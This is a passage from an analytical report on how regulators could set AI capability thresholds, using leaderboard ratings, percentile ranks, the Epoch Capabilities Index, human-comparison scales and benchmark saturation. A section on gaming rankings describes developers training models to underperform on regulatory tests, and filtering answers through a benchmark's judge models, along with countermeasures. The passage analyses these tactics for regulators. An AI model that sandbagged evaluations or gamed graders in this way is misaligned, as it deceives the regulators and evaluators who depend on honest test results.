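Here r_A and r_B are the two ratings. This is the earlier S-shaped curve with a slope of 1 and the opponent's strength in place of the task's difficulty. Leaderboards usually rescale the ratings to resemble chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. On that scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, not counting ties.

The formula contains only the difference between the ratings. Adding the same number c to both changes nothing, because:

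(r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B

Three models rated 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400 would therefore get the same predictions if their ratings were 0, 100 and 200, so no number of votes can show which set is right. A rule that requires "a rating of at least 1,300" has no fixed meaning until someone decides where the scale starts.

That decision can itself cause drift. Suppose a leaderboard keeps the average rating at 1,000, and three models have ratings of 900, 1,000 and 1,100. A fourth model enters at 1,300, which raises the average to 1,075, so the leaderboard subtracts 75 from every rating. The model that was at 1,000 is now at 925, below a pass mark of 1,000, although it would still win the same share of votes against each of its old opponents. Holding one model's rating constant as an anchor prevents this, and capability scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index use anchors for the same reason.

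Even with an anchor, a rating measures which answer people prefer. If both models get a legal question wrong, one of them still wins the vote. The rating also depends on what visitors ask. A model that is good at poetry and bad at tax law will do well on a site where people mostly ask for poems, and a single number can't show this. These are serious gaps if the rating is meant to show that a model performs "competently", because a model could win 64% of its contests while most of its answers were unusable.

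### Ten near-copies and a weak year

A rule can use places in a ranking instead of ratings, but then the result depends on how many models there are.

Suppose a rule counts a model as competent if it outperforms at least half of the other models on the market. Out of 20 models, one made by a small company ranks sixth. It beats 14 of the 19 others, which puts it at the 74th percentile. A rival whose model ranks third then releases ten near-copies of it, each adjusted slightly for a different industry. The small company's model still beats the same 14 models, but now out of 29, so it falls to the 48th percentile and no longer counts as competent, even though no developer has built anything more capable than what already existed. If the maker of the worst model had released ten near-copies of that model instead, the small company's model would have risen to the 83rd percentile.

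Counting places from the top has a similar problem. If a rule covers the five best models and the leading developer releases five versions of its model, those versions take all five places. The second-best developer then has no duties under the rule, however capable its model is.

The obvious remedy is to count near-copies as one model. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything that a developer derives from one large training run as the same model. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. A ranking could borrow these rules, although their purpose is to decide who is responsible for a model. They would still count a model trained from scratch to imitate a rival's answers as a separate model.

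Bradley–Terry ratings are less affected by copies. If the formula describes the votes well, adding ten more copies of a strong opponent changes the ranks but not the rating gaps between the other models.

A cutoff set at a fixed number of places in a ranking also doesn't depend on how good the models are. For example, a rule could apply to the five best models released each year, all scored on the same test, whether their scores are high or low.

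| Place | Score in a strong year | Score in a weak year |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 91 | 84 |
| 2nd | 89 | 76 |
| 3rd | 88 | 69 |
| 4th | 86 | 63 |
| 5th | 85 | 57 |
| 6th | 82 | 55 |

The rule covers a model with 57 points in the weak year and exempts one with 82 points in the strong year. If only four developers released a model in a given year, the rule would cover all four regardless of their scores.

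This failure can happen only if the ranking covers a limited period. If it included every model ever released, and nobody withdrew one, the fifth-place score could never fall. A weak year also seems unlikely for AI as a whole while models are improving quickly. It is more plausible in a smaller category, such as models for one language or models small enough to run on a phone, where one developer skipping a year could change the list.

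### Whether AI models form a population

Copies and weak years are symptoms of a more general problem that Burden described in 2024. A norm-referenced measure such as IQ works only if its reference population is reasonably stable, and he argues that AI models don't form one. Training a leading model is so expensive that only a few exist at each size, and developers move on to larger ones before anyone can study how much models of the same kind vary. Researchers don't know whether training the same design twice on the same data produces similar systems, or how much later adjustments change them. He concludes that evaluators should move towards criterion-referenced measures unless a stable population emerges, which he thinks is unlikely.

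The argument also applies to the difficulty of questions. A question's difficulty, measured by the share of test-takers who fail it, can change within months when the test-takers are models. If 12 of 20 models fail a question, its failure rate is 60%. If developers then release 30 stronger models that all answer it correctly, the rate for the same question falls to 24%. Burden warns that difficulty estimates for such a small and changing group may change too often to be useful.

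There are many more models now than in 2024, but a longer list isn't necessarily a better sample, because models from one developer often share training data and methods. Eight developers made all 33 models in the study by Hobbhahn and colleagues, and seven of the models came from Meta. The 33 models therefore provide less independent evidence than 33 unrelated people would.

However, Hobbhahn and colleagues found that their ranking hardly depended on which models they included. They removed models at random, recalculated the weights, and compared the new order with the old one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. When they removed 20 of the 33 models, tau averaged 0.98, which means that about 99% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. With only three models left to set the weights, tau averaged 0.81, and about 91% of pairs stayed in the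 same order.

This result supports comparisons with a named model, because it suggests that GPT-4o would outscore mostly the same models whichever others the evaluator tested. But a percentile still depends on which models are included. GPT-4o outscores 24 of the 32 other models, which puts it at the 75th percentile. Without Meta's seven models, all of which score lower, it would outscore 17 of 25 and fall to the 68th percentile, even if the remaining models stayed in the same order. The test also removed models at random from a single batch, so it can't show whether the ranking would hold if a new kind of model were strong where the old ones were weak. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves describe these populations of models and benchmarks as "volatile".

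Burden's argument seems right about percentiles and difficulty estimates, but weaker against the simple claim that one model is better than another on a given set of tests.

### When a moving reference makes sense

The main practical argument for comparing models with other models is that it requires no human baseline. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that developers usually run benchmarks on their models anyway. They would let developers of clearly weaker models stop after one cheap test, so that few have to pay for the expensive ones. Comparing models with each other also works for tasks that no person can do.

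A moving reference can also be useful in a rule. The UK government focused its summit on the frontier because it expected much more powerful models soon and thought their capabilities would be hard to predict, sometimes even for their developers. If the concern is unfamiliar risks, the rule should cover whichever models are first to do something new. A fixed level would eventually cover hundreds of ordinary models, leaving the regulator less time for the few that nobody understands yet. The Commission's reading of Article 3(64) suits a rule aimed at unfamiliar risks.

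The argument is weaker when the concern is a particular danger. A model that can help someone attack a power station can still do so just as well after a better model comes out. The danger may be smaller if defences have since improved, but a ranking doesn't measure defences. How quickly the reference rises therefore matters a good deal to a regulator, because it determines how soon such a model would leave the stricter tier.

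The argument is weak for a generality cutoff. A model that drafts contracts, fixes code and explains tax forms can still do all three when other models improve, and its users depend on it as much as before. Article 3(63) requires a model to perform a wide range of tasks competently, and nothing in that wording suggests that a model should stop being general-purpose because others have overtaken it.

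### How developers can game a ranking

Leaderboards bring publicity, which gives developers a reason to aim for a high ranking. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it cited a high Arena rating that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked far lower. Burden argues more generally that the pressure to publish record results leads researchers to optimise for benchmark scores and put less effort into studying what their models can do.

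A developer can also raise its score without a special version, by testing several models privately and publishing only the best result. Suppose it enters ten equally good variants, and chance errors in the ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average. On the chess-like scale, 15 points corresponds to winning 52% of votes instead of 50%, which users would hardly notice, but it could move the model up several places if the leading models are close together.

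Once a high rank brings legal duties, some developers will want a low one. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways to get it. A developer could train its model to do badly on the relevant tests, or run the tests in a way that doesn't show all the model can do. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight in their formula, so it is the easiest benchmark to target. Qwen2.5-72B would drop below GPT-4o's combined score if it lost 3.6 percentage points on that benchmark.

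As countermeasures, they suggest that the regulator could forbid training on the test questions, look for suspicious patterns in the results, and rely on whistleblowers. It could also repeat the tests and use its own result if that is substantially higher. They also expect companies to worry about their reputation, since a poor score on a well-known benchmark puts off customers. That should help with public benchmarks, but much less with a confidential test whose results only the regulator sees. DeepSeek-R1's place near the bottom of their table shows that an honest mistake in testing can look just like deliberate underperformance.

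MLCommons instead keeps secret which AI models judge the responses in its benchmark. A developer who knew could use the same models to filter its system's answers and get a perfect score, even if the system weren't perfectly safe.

Gaming scores does more damage when models are the reference, because one developer's score can change whether a rule covers another developer's model. Suppose a rule covers every model within 5 points of the best one. The best model's true score is 90 and a rival scores 86, so the rule covers both. If the best model's developer inflates its score to 93 for publicity, the rival is 7 points behind and the rule no longer covers it. A fixed cutoff of 85 points would still cover the rival.

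## Common capability scales built from model results

Models are easy to compare when they have been tested on the same benchmarks, but often they haven't been. Developers stop running old benchmarks once most models do well on them, and few people test old models on new benchmarks. A capability scale allows comparison despite these gaps by giving each model a single number, estimated from whatever results exist. A cutoff could then be a point on the scale instead of a score on one benchmark.

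Ho and colleagues built such a scale in 2025. Three of the five researchers work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Epoch AI applies the same method to newer data in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which used 41 benchmarks by June 2026.

### How overlapping tests connect the models

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would give 6,802 scores, so about four fifths are missing. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then fitted the S-shaped response curve to the scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope.

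An invented example shows how this works when models have taken different tests. An old model scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a medium one. A newer model scores 73% on the medium test and 27% on a hard one. If every slope is 1, a score of 73% puts a model one unit above the test, and 27% puts it one unit below. If we set the easy test at 0, the old model is at 1, the medium test at 2, the newer model at 3 and the hard test at 4. The curve also predicts scores on tests the models never took. The old model would get about 5% on the hard test, and the newer one about 95% on the easy test.

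The medium test is the only link between the two models here, so an error in its results also distorts other estimates. Suppose the newer model had seen some of the medium test's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 50%. Its true capability would then be 2 instead of 3, and the hard test's true difficulty would be 3 instead of 4. Real data contain many links, so one bad test does less damage.

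Real scores also never fit together this neatly, so a computer searches for the values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The predictions are typically off by about 10 percentage points. Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models do badly on them, and it is hard to tell from low scores how far a test is beyond the models' abilities. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

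### Why someone has to choose the zero and the unit

The curve depends only on the slope multiplied by the gap between capability and difficulty, so it does not fix the scale's zero point or unit. For a single model and benchmark, adding the same number to capability and difficulty leaves the result unchanged, as does doubling both and halving the slope.

| Version of the scale | Capability | Difficulty | Slope | Slope × gap | Predicted score |
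|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Every value raised by 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Every value multiplied by 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 73% |

All three versions predict identical scores for every model on every benchmark, so more data can't show which version is right. The zero is also arbitrary in Arena's ratings, but their formula fixes the slope at 1, which fixes the unit. Here each benchmark has its own slope, so the unit is arbitrary too.

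Ho and colleagues anchor their scale to WinoGrande, a benchmark in which a model works out which noun a pronoun refers to. They set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which fixes the scale's zero point and unit. Using a different benchmark as the anchor made little difference to their results.

The Epoch Capabilities Index sets its scale using two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The first score anchors the scale, and the 20-point gap between the two determines the size of a unit. Epoch AI describes the scale as arbitrary and chose these numbers only to put the values in a convenient range. An index of 0 does not mean zero capability, and the index has no maximum.

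The spacing of the values also depends on a choice, which is the formula of the curve. Replace each capability C with A = e^C and each difficulty D with B = e^D, and the curve becomes:

score = A^α / (A^α + B^α)

The predictions are the same, but capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 are now 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the second step is much larger than the first. *General capability*, a forum post about measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ for this reason, since the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. This is a serious objection to claims about how fast AI is improving, but it hardly matters for a cutoff, because both versions rank the models in the same order. A pass mark at C = 2 selects the same models as one at A = 7.4.

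### Converting one scale to the other

On the scale of Ho and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The index puts them at 130 and 150, so a capability C converts as follows:

index = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81)

One unit on the older scale is therefore about 23.8 index points. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 is 0.21 units below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so it converts to 130 − 5.0, or 125.0. WinoGrande's difficulty of 0 converts to about 87.

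The table compares some converted values with those in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which come from a later fit.

| Model | Ho and colleagues' scale | Converted to the index | Published index, later fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.2 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 (anchor) | 130 (anchor) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 139.8 | 141.6 |
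| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 150 (anchor) | 150 (anchor) |

The conversion is exact within a single fit but approximate between fits, because the distances between models stay only roughly in proportion, as the table shows. It also requires the same versions of the anchor models. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the October version scores about 4 points higher on the index than the June version, which is the anchor. GPT-5 has several settings for how long it reasons, including "high".

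### What a value on the scale means

A pass mark of 140 is hard to defend if nobody can explain what a model at 140 can do. One way to explain it is to look up the test scores of models near that value. In an early fit of Epoch AI's index, models between 140 and 141 scored 69% to 78% on practice problems for an American mathematics competition and 6% to 11% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A panel could discuss whether those scores are good enough, much as Angoff's judges discuss a borderline candidate.

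Another way is to convert capability into METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues find that this formula fits METR's results well, with the horizon in minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a capability of 2.22, it gives 37 minutes, while METR measured about 50 minutes. This is close enough for a rough interpretation, but probably not for deciding whether a model is above or below a legal threshold.

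Both translations describe tasks, but the scale remains model-referenced. A benchmark counts as difficult because AI models did badly on it, whether or not it requires much skill. A model's position on the scale therefore depends on which other models Epoch AI has tested and which benchmarks those models did badly on.

### Old values move when the data change

Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so each new fit can change the index of a model that nobody has retested. It warns that values "may shift slightly" for this reason. For example, when Ho and colleagues repeated their main analysis, which covers models from 2023 onwards, with about 100 additional scores from earlier years, GPT-5 fell from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4 rose from 1.60 to 1.62.

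Some revisions of the index have been larger. The early fit covered 147 models, the newest from September 2025, and the later one covered models up to December 2025.

| Model | Early fit | Later fit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 144.25 | 146.76 | +2.51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (longest reasoning) | 139.22 | 141.63 | +2.41 |
| Kimi K2 | 134.87 | 140.36 | +5.49 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.69 | 125.80 | +0.11 |
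| Llama 2-70B | 116.83 | 113.64 | −3.19 |
| LLaMA-7B | 96.01 | 91.44 | −4.57 |

At least four models would have failed a pass mark of 140 under the early fit and passed it under the later one: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025). The same pass mark therefore became easier to reach.

Most of the models in the table moved away from 130. Those between the anchors rose, and the two weakest fell. A narrower capability gap between the two anchors would produce this pattern. Suppose new tests lower Ho and colleagues' estimate of GPT-5's capability from 2.65 to 2.55. GPT-5 stays at 150 because it is an anchor, but the 20 index points between the anchors now span 0.74 units of capability instead of 0.84. Each unit then equals 27.0 points, and o3 rises from 146.7 to 148.9 with no new results of its own. Because an anchor's index score is fixed, any change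 in the evidence about its capability changes the other models' scores instead.

The later fit also changed one anchor, setting GPT-5 to 150 at its "high" reasoning setting instead of "medium". The early fit had put GPT-5 (high) at 149.63, so this stretched the scale by only about 2%, which would raise o3 by 0.3 points. The remaining score changes must come from new results and changes in method, such as using one value per model instead of one per setting. Stretching alone can't explain why Kimi K2's distance from 130 more than doubled.

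Even without new models, corrections to a benchmark can change the index. Epoch AI rescales scores when it knows some of a benchmark's questions are faulty. The original FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers, so the highest possible score was 57%. A raw score of 27% now counts as 27/57, or about 47%. The correction is sensible, but it changes the evidence about the benchmark's difficulty, and so potentially about every model tested on it.

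The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. A rule that used the index would therefore have to specify a particular fit as well as a number. The anchors may also be revisited, according to the index's current page, and Epoch AI staff described keeping them as a "rough plan" in discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

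The published intervals are also too wide for small differences to mean much. In the later fit, Kimi K2's interval runs from 136.4 to 142.4, and GPT-4's from 114.6 to 132.7. The anchors have no intervals because their values were chosen rather than estimated.

### Placing people on the same scale

None of this shows how a model compares with people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to add that comparison in March 2026. It sorted published human results on the same benchmarks into groups and treated each group as if it were another AI model, so the curve gave each group a capability score.

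| Group | Capability | Some of the results behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Crowd workers scored 34.5% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | People with or studying for PhDs in other fields scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Two samples of specialists scored 69.7% and 81.2% on GPQA Diamond |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Several teams together solved 35% of FrontierMath |
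| Top performer | 4.53 | One mathematics olympiad medallist scored 90% on MATH |

In this fit, Gemini 2.5 Pro is at 2.54, level with the domain experts, and GPT-5 is at 2.81, between the experts and the committee. These values aren't on the same scale as those of Ho and colleagues, where GPT-5 is at 2.65. Converting the expert level into index points would require the values of both anchor models in the Lab's own fit.

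Most of the human groups have only two to four results. The top-performer level comes from two people, the medallist and the best player at GeoBench, a test of recognising places from photographs. The committee's results include 79.6% on a finance benchmark, but that figure measures how often experts agreed with each other, not how well they did. The groups are too small and too mixed for a pass mark "at the level of a domain expert" to be read as a percentile of skilled adults.

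The bigger problem is that the Lab had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks because people find them easy. When it included all 38, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

Average people can rank above experts on this scale because it measures difficulty by what AI models find hard. Suppose models do badly on a set of visual puzzles, which puts the test's difficulty at 3. Average people score 90% on it, which gives them a capability of 5.2 with a slope of 1. Experts score 80% on a science test with a difficulty of 2, which gives them a capability of 3.4. Neither group took the other's test, so these estimates don't reflect that the experts would do well on both.

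When the Lab added estimates for some of the missing scores, most expert groups moved back above the average human, whose place on the scale still seemed implausibly high. Testing more people on both kinds of task would help, but it would not remove the underlying conflict, because the puzzles are easy for people and the science is hard, while the reverse is true for many models.

Removing the eight benchmarks gives a believable order, but it also removes the easy tests that a generality cutoff needs. Reaching the expert level on the remaining 30 benchmarks shows that a model can solve technical problems, but not that it has ordinary common sense. The Lab warns that its levels don't show that a model could replace an expert at work.

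### Four scales for people and models

In September 2026 the Lab tried to solve the problem by giving each person or model four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and a strong ability can compensate for a weak one:

score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the four abilities, a₁ to a₄ are the benchmark's weights, d is its difficulty, and g is the score from random guessing. A puzzle test can have nearly all its weight on one ability and a chemistry test on another, so average people can do well at puzzles without appearing to be good at chemistry.

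The four scales are abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks such as software projects, and older question-answering tests. Nine groups of people now take part, including two groups of strong secondary-school students. Results differ a good deal between scales.

| Scale | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every group |
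| Long practical tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Abstract reasoning | Probably above average people, but below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on the best models |

The result for science is less impressive than it sounds, because such tests reward remembering facts from a whole field. On a chemistry benchmark, specialists with PhDs scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, but no chemist knows all of chemistry. On this scale, every model in the analysis from 2023 onwards is above the human groups, whereas in the March version, models overtook domain experts only in 2025. The result evidently depends a lot on which benchmarks count as science and which people count as experts.

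The groups changed between the two versions. The olympiad medallist who scored 90% on MATH was a top performer in the March version and a domain expert in the September version. An estimated score of 89.8% on MMLU moved from the domain-expert group to the group of top secondary-school students.

Estimating four abilities also requires more data than estimating one, and little is available. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, an average of about six scores per test-taker. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of scales until the Lab assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at every ability and that new models in a series tend to be better than the previous ones.

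Both assumptions are reasonable, but the first affects the result. The analysis places the best models below experts on abstract reasoning partly because it assumes that experts are at least as good as average people, who did well on the puzzles.

Even with these assumptions, 4 of the 10 runs place the human groups differently from the other six. On abstract reasoning, the best models are above the average person in the six runs but below in the four. On long practical tasks, the four runs place the human groups so much lower that models would soon overtake all of them. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well. If a generality cutoff required a model to match the average person on every scale, the same evidence would support both a pass and a fail.

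### Whether one number is enough

The four-scale version predicted held-out test scores much better than a single scale did. But that comparison includes people, whose strengths are unlike those of any model. A single scale could still work well for comparing models only with each other.

The evidence from Ho and colleagues is fairly good. They compared each model's score with the score that a single capability predicts. The predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25.

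The errors follow a pattern, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses photographs, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes nearly the same data and finds one dominant dimension and a much smaller second one. Models high on the second dimension are good at programming but relatively weak at vision and mathematics, a combination typical of Claude models.

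Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports that rankings on different benchmarks mostly agree. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for those of different kinds.

Part of this agreement arises because models improve over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2022 at nearly everything, whether or not the skills are related. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives improvement over time as one reason for some of the high correlations.

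In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) finds that a single general factor explains 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, compared with 40% to 60% for tests of human intelligence. To try to remove the effect of time, he fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and repeats the analysis on how far each model is above or below the line. The general factor still explains 77% of the variation, so models that score well for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on the others.

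He also argues that the general factor is getting weaker as developers specialise and add tools. It explains 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. On a set of four benchmarks, the share falls to 64% among the most recent models, though that group contains only four models.

This decline may be real, but the evidence is weak. Seven models is a very small sample, and average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When several models are close to the top of a test, chance accounts for more of the difference between them, which lowers the correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before. Krakauer also shuffled the scores at random 10,000 times to see how large a factor could arise by chance. In every analysis, including those of both periods, the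 first factor was larger than chance would produce and the second was not.

He then removes the general factor entirely. The remaining scores have an average correlation of −0.24 between tests, which he interprets as a trade-off in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. Most of this negative correlation is a mathematical result of removing the factor. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the general factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. The five remainders then add up to about zero for every model. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation r must satisfy 5 + 20r = 0, which gives −0.25 for any set of models.

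After accounting for the general factor, scores in competition mathematics still correlate with scores on hard science questions, and scores in school arithmetic with scores in programming. This suggests some specialisation beyond the general factor, though researchers disagree on how much. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study of language models found three factors and another found only one, and argues that such results are unreliable unless the tests cover a wide enough range of abilities.

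A strong general factor makes it easier to rank models on limited data, but it doesn't make the index a measure of generality. The factor describes how models differ on the tests people chose to run. A weakness hardly affects the index if every model shares it or no benchmark covers it. GPT-5 is the upper anchor of the scale, yet it scored zero for storing new long-term memories under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

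Like an average score, the index lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so a model at 140 could be incompetent at several kinds of task. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may get a low index despite being very capable in their own field, but this is acceptable for a generality cutoff, which a specialist should fail.

Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 has mathematics scores typical of a model with a general index of 160. A rule could set a pass mark on each index, so that good programming couldn't compensate for bad mathematics. But three technical subjects cover much less than the "wide range of distinct tasks" in the AI Act. An index for law or teaching would need several benchmarks on which many models have already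 been tested.

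## What benchmark saturation does to each kind of cutoff

Every kind of cutoff needs a test that can distinguish between models, and tests become less able to do this as models improve. Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so some of the tests behind a rule meant to last longer will saturate while it is still in use. How much this matters depends on the kind of cutoff.

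### How to measure saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are that close together but well below the highest achievable score, the benchmark has stagnated, perhaps because the best models share a weakness. A new kind of model may then spread the scores out again.

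Neither condition depends on human performance. Models can outperform humans on a test and still differ clearly from each other, or they can all be stuck far below the human level.

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into an index. With s₁ as the best score and s₅ as the fifth best, both written as fractions:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

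SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, R is the gap divided by SE, and m is the effective number of questions. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and a value from 0.01 up to 0.3 counts as low.

Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of questions rather than the number itself, because benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions would otherwise almost never count as saturated. This choice has a large effect. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 93% on a test of 1,000 questions.

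| | m = √1,000, or about 31.6 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 6.0 points | 1.1 points |
| R | 0.34 | 1.88 |
| Saturation index | 0.89 (high) | 0.03 (low) |

When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index on their own data using the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore good for comparing benchmarks but poor for judging whether a particular one is saturated.

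A "low" index doesn't guarantee a clear gap either. The usual 95% test requires an R of at least 1.96, so the two models in the right-hand column narrowly fail it. However, the formula is meant for models that answered different questions. These two answered the same ones, so evaluators can learn more by comparing their answers question by question. If the leader gets 40 questions right that the other model misses, and misses 20 that the other gets right, R rises to about 2.6.

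### Which benchmarks saturate

By the default index, 29 of the 60 text benchmarks in the study have high saturation. An obvious case is MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five questions. But the index doesn't measure whether scores are near a ceiling, so the 29 include some benchmarks whose scores have merely stagnated. LiveBench, whose developers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79%.

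Of the benchmarks released within the past two years, 43% are saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This difference isn't statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together. Part of the effect of the number of questions comes from the formula, since more questions mean a larger m and so a lower index.

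Keeping the test private made no detectable difference to saturation, and neither did asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice. The evidence on privacy is limited, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Still, a regulator shouldn't count on privacy to keep a test useful for a decade.

### A pass mark needs precision only near the line

A saturated test is little help in ranking the best models, but it can still show whether a model meets a fixed pass mark. Suppose competence starts at 60% on a test of 1,000 questions. The margin of error near that score is about 3 points, so a model with 66% clearly passes and one with 54% clearly fails. The leading models pass whether their true scores are 93% or 95%.

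For a mark near the top, the margin of error in points is smaller, but the response curve is also flatter, so each point represents a larger difference in ability. On the S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, the margin in units of ability is 1.96 / √(nP(1 − P)), where n is the number of questions and P is the expected score.

| Expected score | Margin in points | Margin in units of ability |
|---|---|---|
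| 60% | ±3.0 | ±0.13 |
| 95% | ±1.4 | ±0.28 |
| 99% | ±0.6 | ±0.62 |

The same 1,000 questions measure ability about five times less precisely at 99% than at 60%.

A saturated test can still work for a low cutoff. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the highest scores in Epoch AI's data from 2025 are just above 90%, and several models are nearly tied there. But a pass mark of 60% would separate Llama 2-70B, which scored 70%, from Falcon-40B, which scored 25%. A test that every leading model passes is also useful in a generality cutoff because a highly specialised model may fail it.

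Newer models may do better on an old public test than on other tasks. LLaMA-33B, from February 2023, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, from September 2024, both have a general index of about 109 in the same data. The first scores 44% on GSM8K and the second 76%, so only the second would pass. The newer model may have trained on more mathematics, or on questions very similar to those in GSM8K. In either case, its score overstates its general capability.

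### When the ceiling is below 100%

Flawed questions can put a high pass mark out of reach. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tasks, for example, require a particular function name that the instructions never mention.

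If no legitimate solution can pass those 82 tasks and all the others are sound, the real ceiling is about 84%. In that case, scores that seemed to stagnate at 81% were close to saturation, and even a perfect programmer would fail a pass mark of 90%, although a model that had memorised the answers might pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them it recalled the missing detail from the software's release notes.

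In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found similar problems when physicists checked six physics benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had scored only 13% on PRISM-Physics, largely because the automatic grader rejected correct answers. Its corrected score was 95%. A regulator relying on the original figure would have thought the test would stay useful for years.

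On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, the same model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% as the set shrank from 202 questions to 116. Nearly all of the increase comes from removing questions, since the number of correct answers went from about 96 to about 91. The physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so any flawed questions it had "passed" stayed in. The corrected score is therefore probably somewhat too high, though it is fair to remove a question that has no right answer.

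Errors in the test do not explain every remaining failure. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) finds that label errors account for more than half of model failures on most of the benchmarks it examines, but that they also hide real failures. It proposes "platinum" benchmarks, which experts check carefully enough that a score of 100% is possible. A rule that required 99% success would need a test of this kind.

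### When people crowd the ceiling too

A human percentile can remain informative after models saturate a benchmark. If skilled adults average 60 points with a wide spread, a model with 97 points is above nearly all of them, and its percentile hardly depends on whether its true score is 96 or 98. The percentile becomes less informative when many people also score near the maximum.

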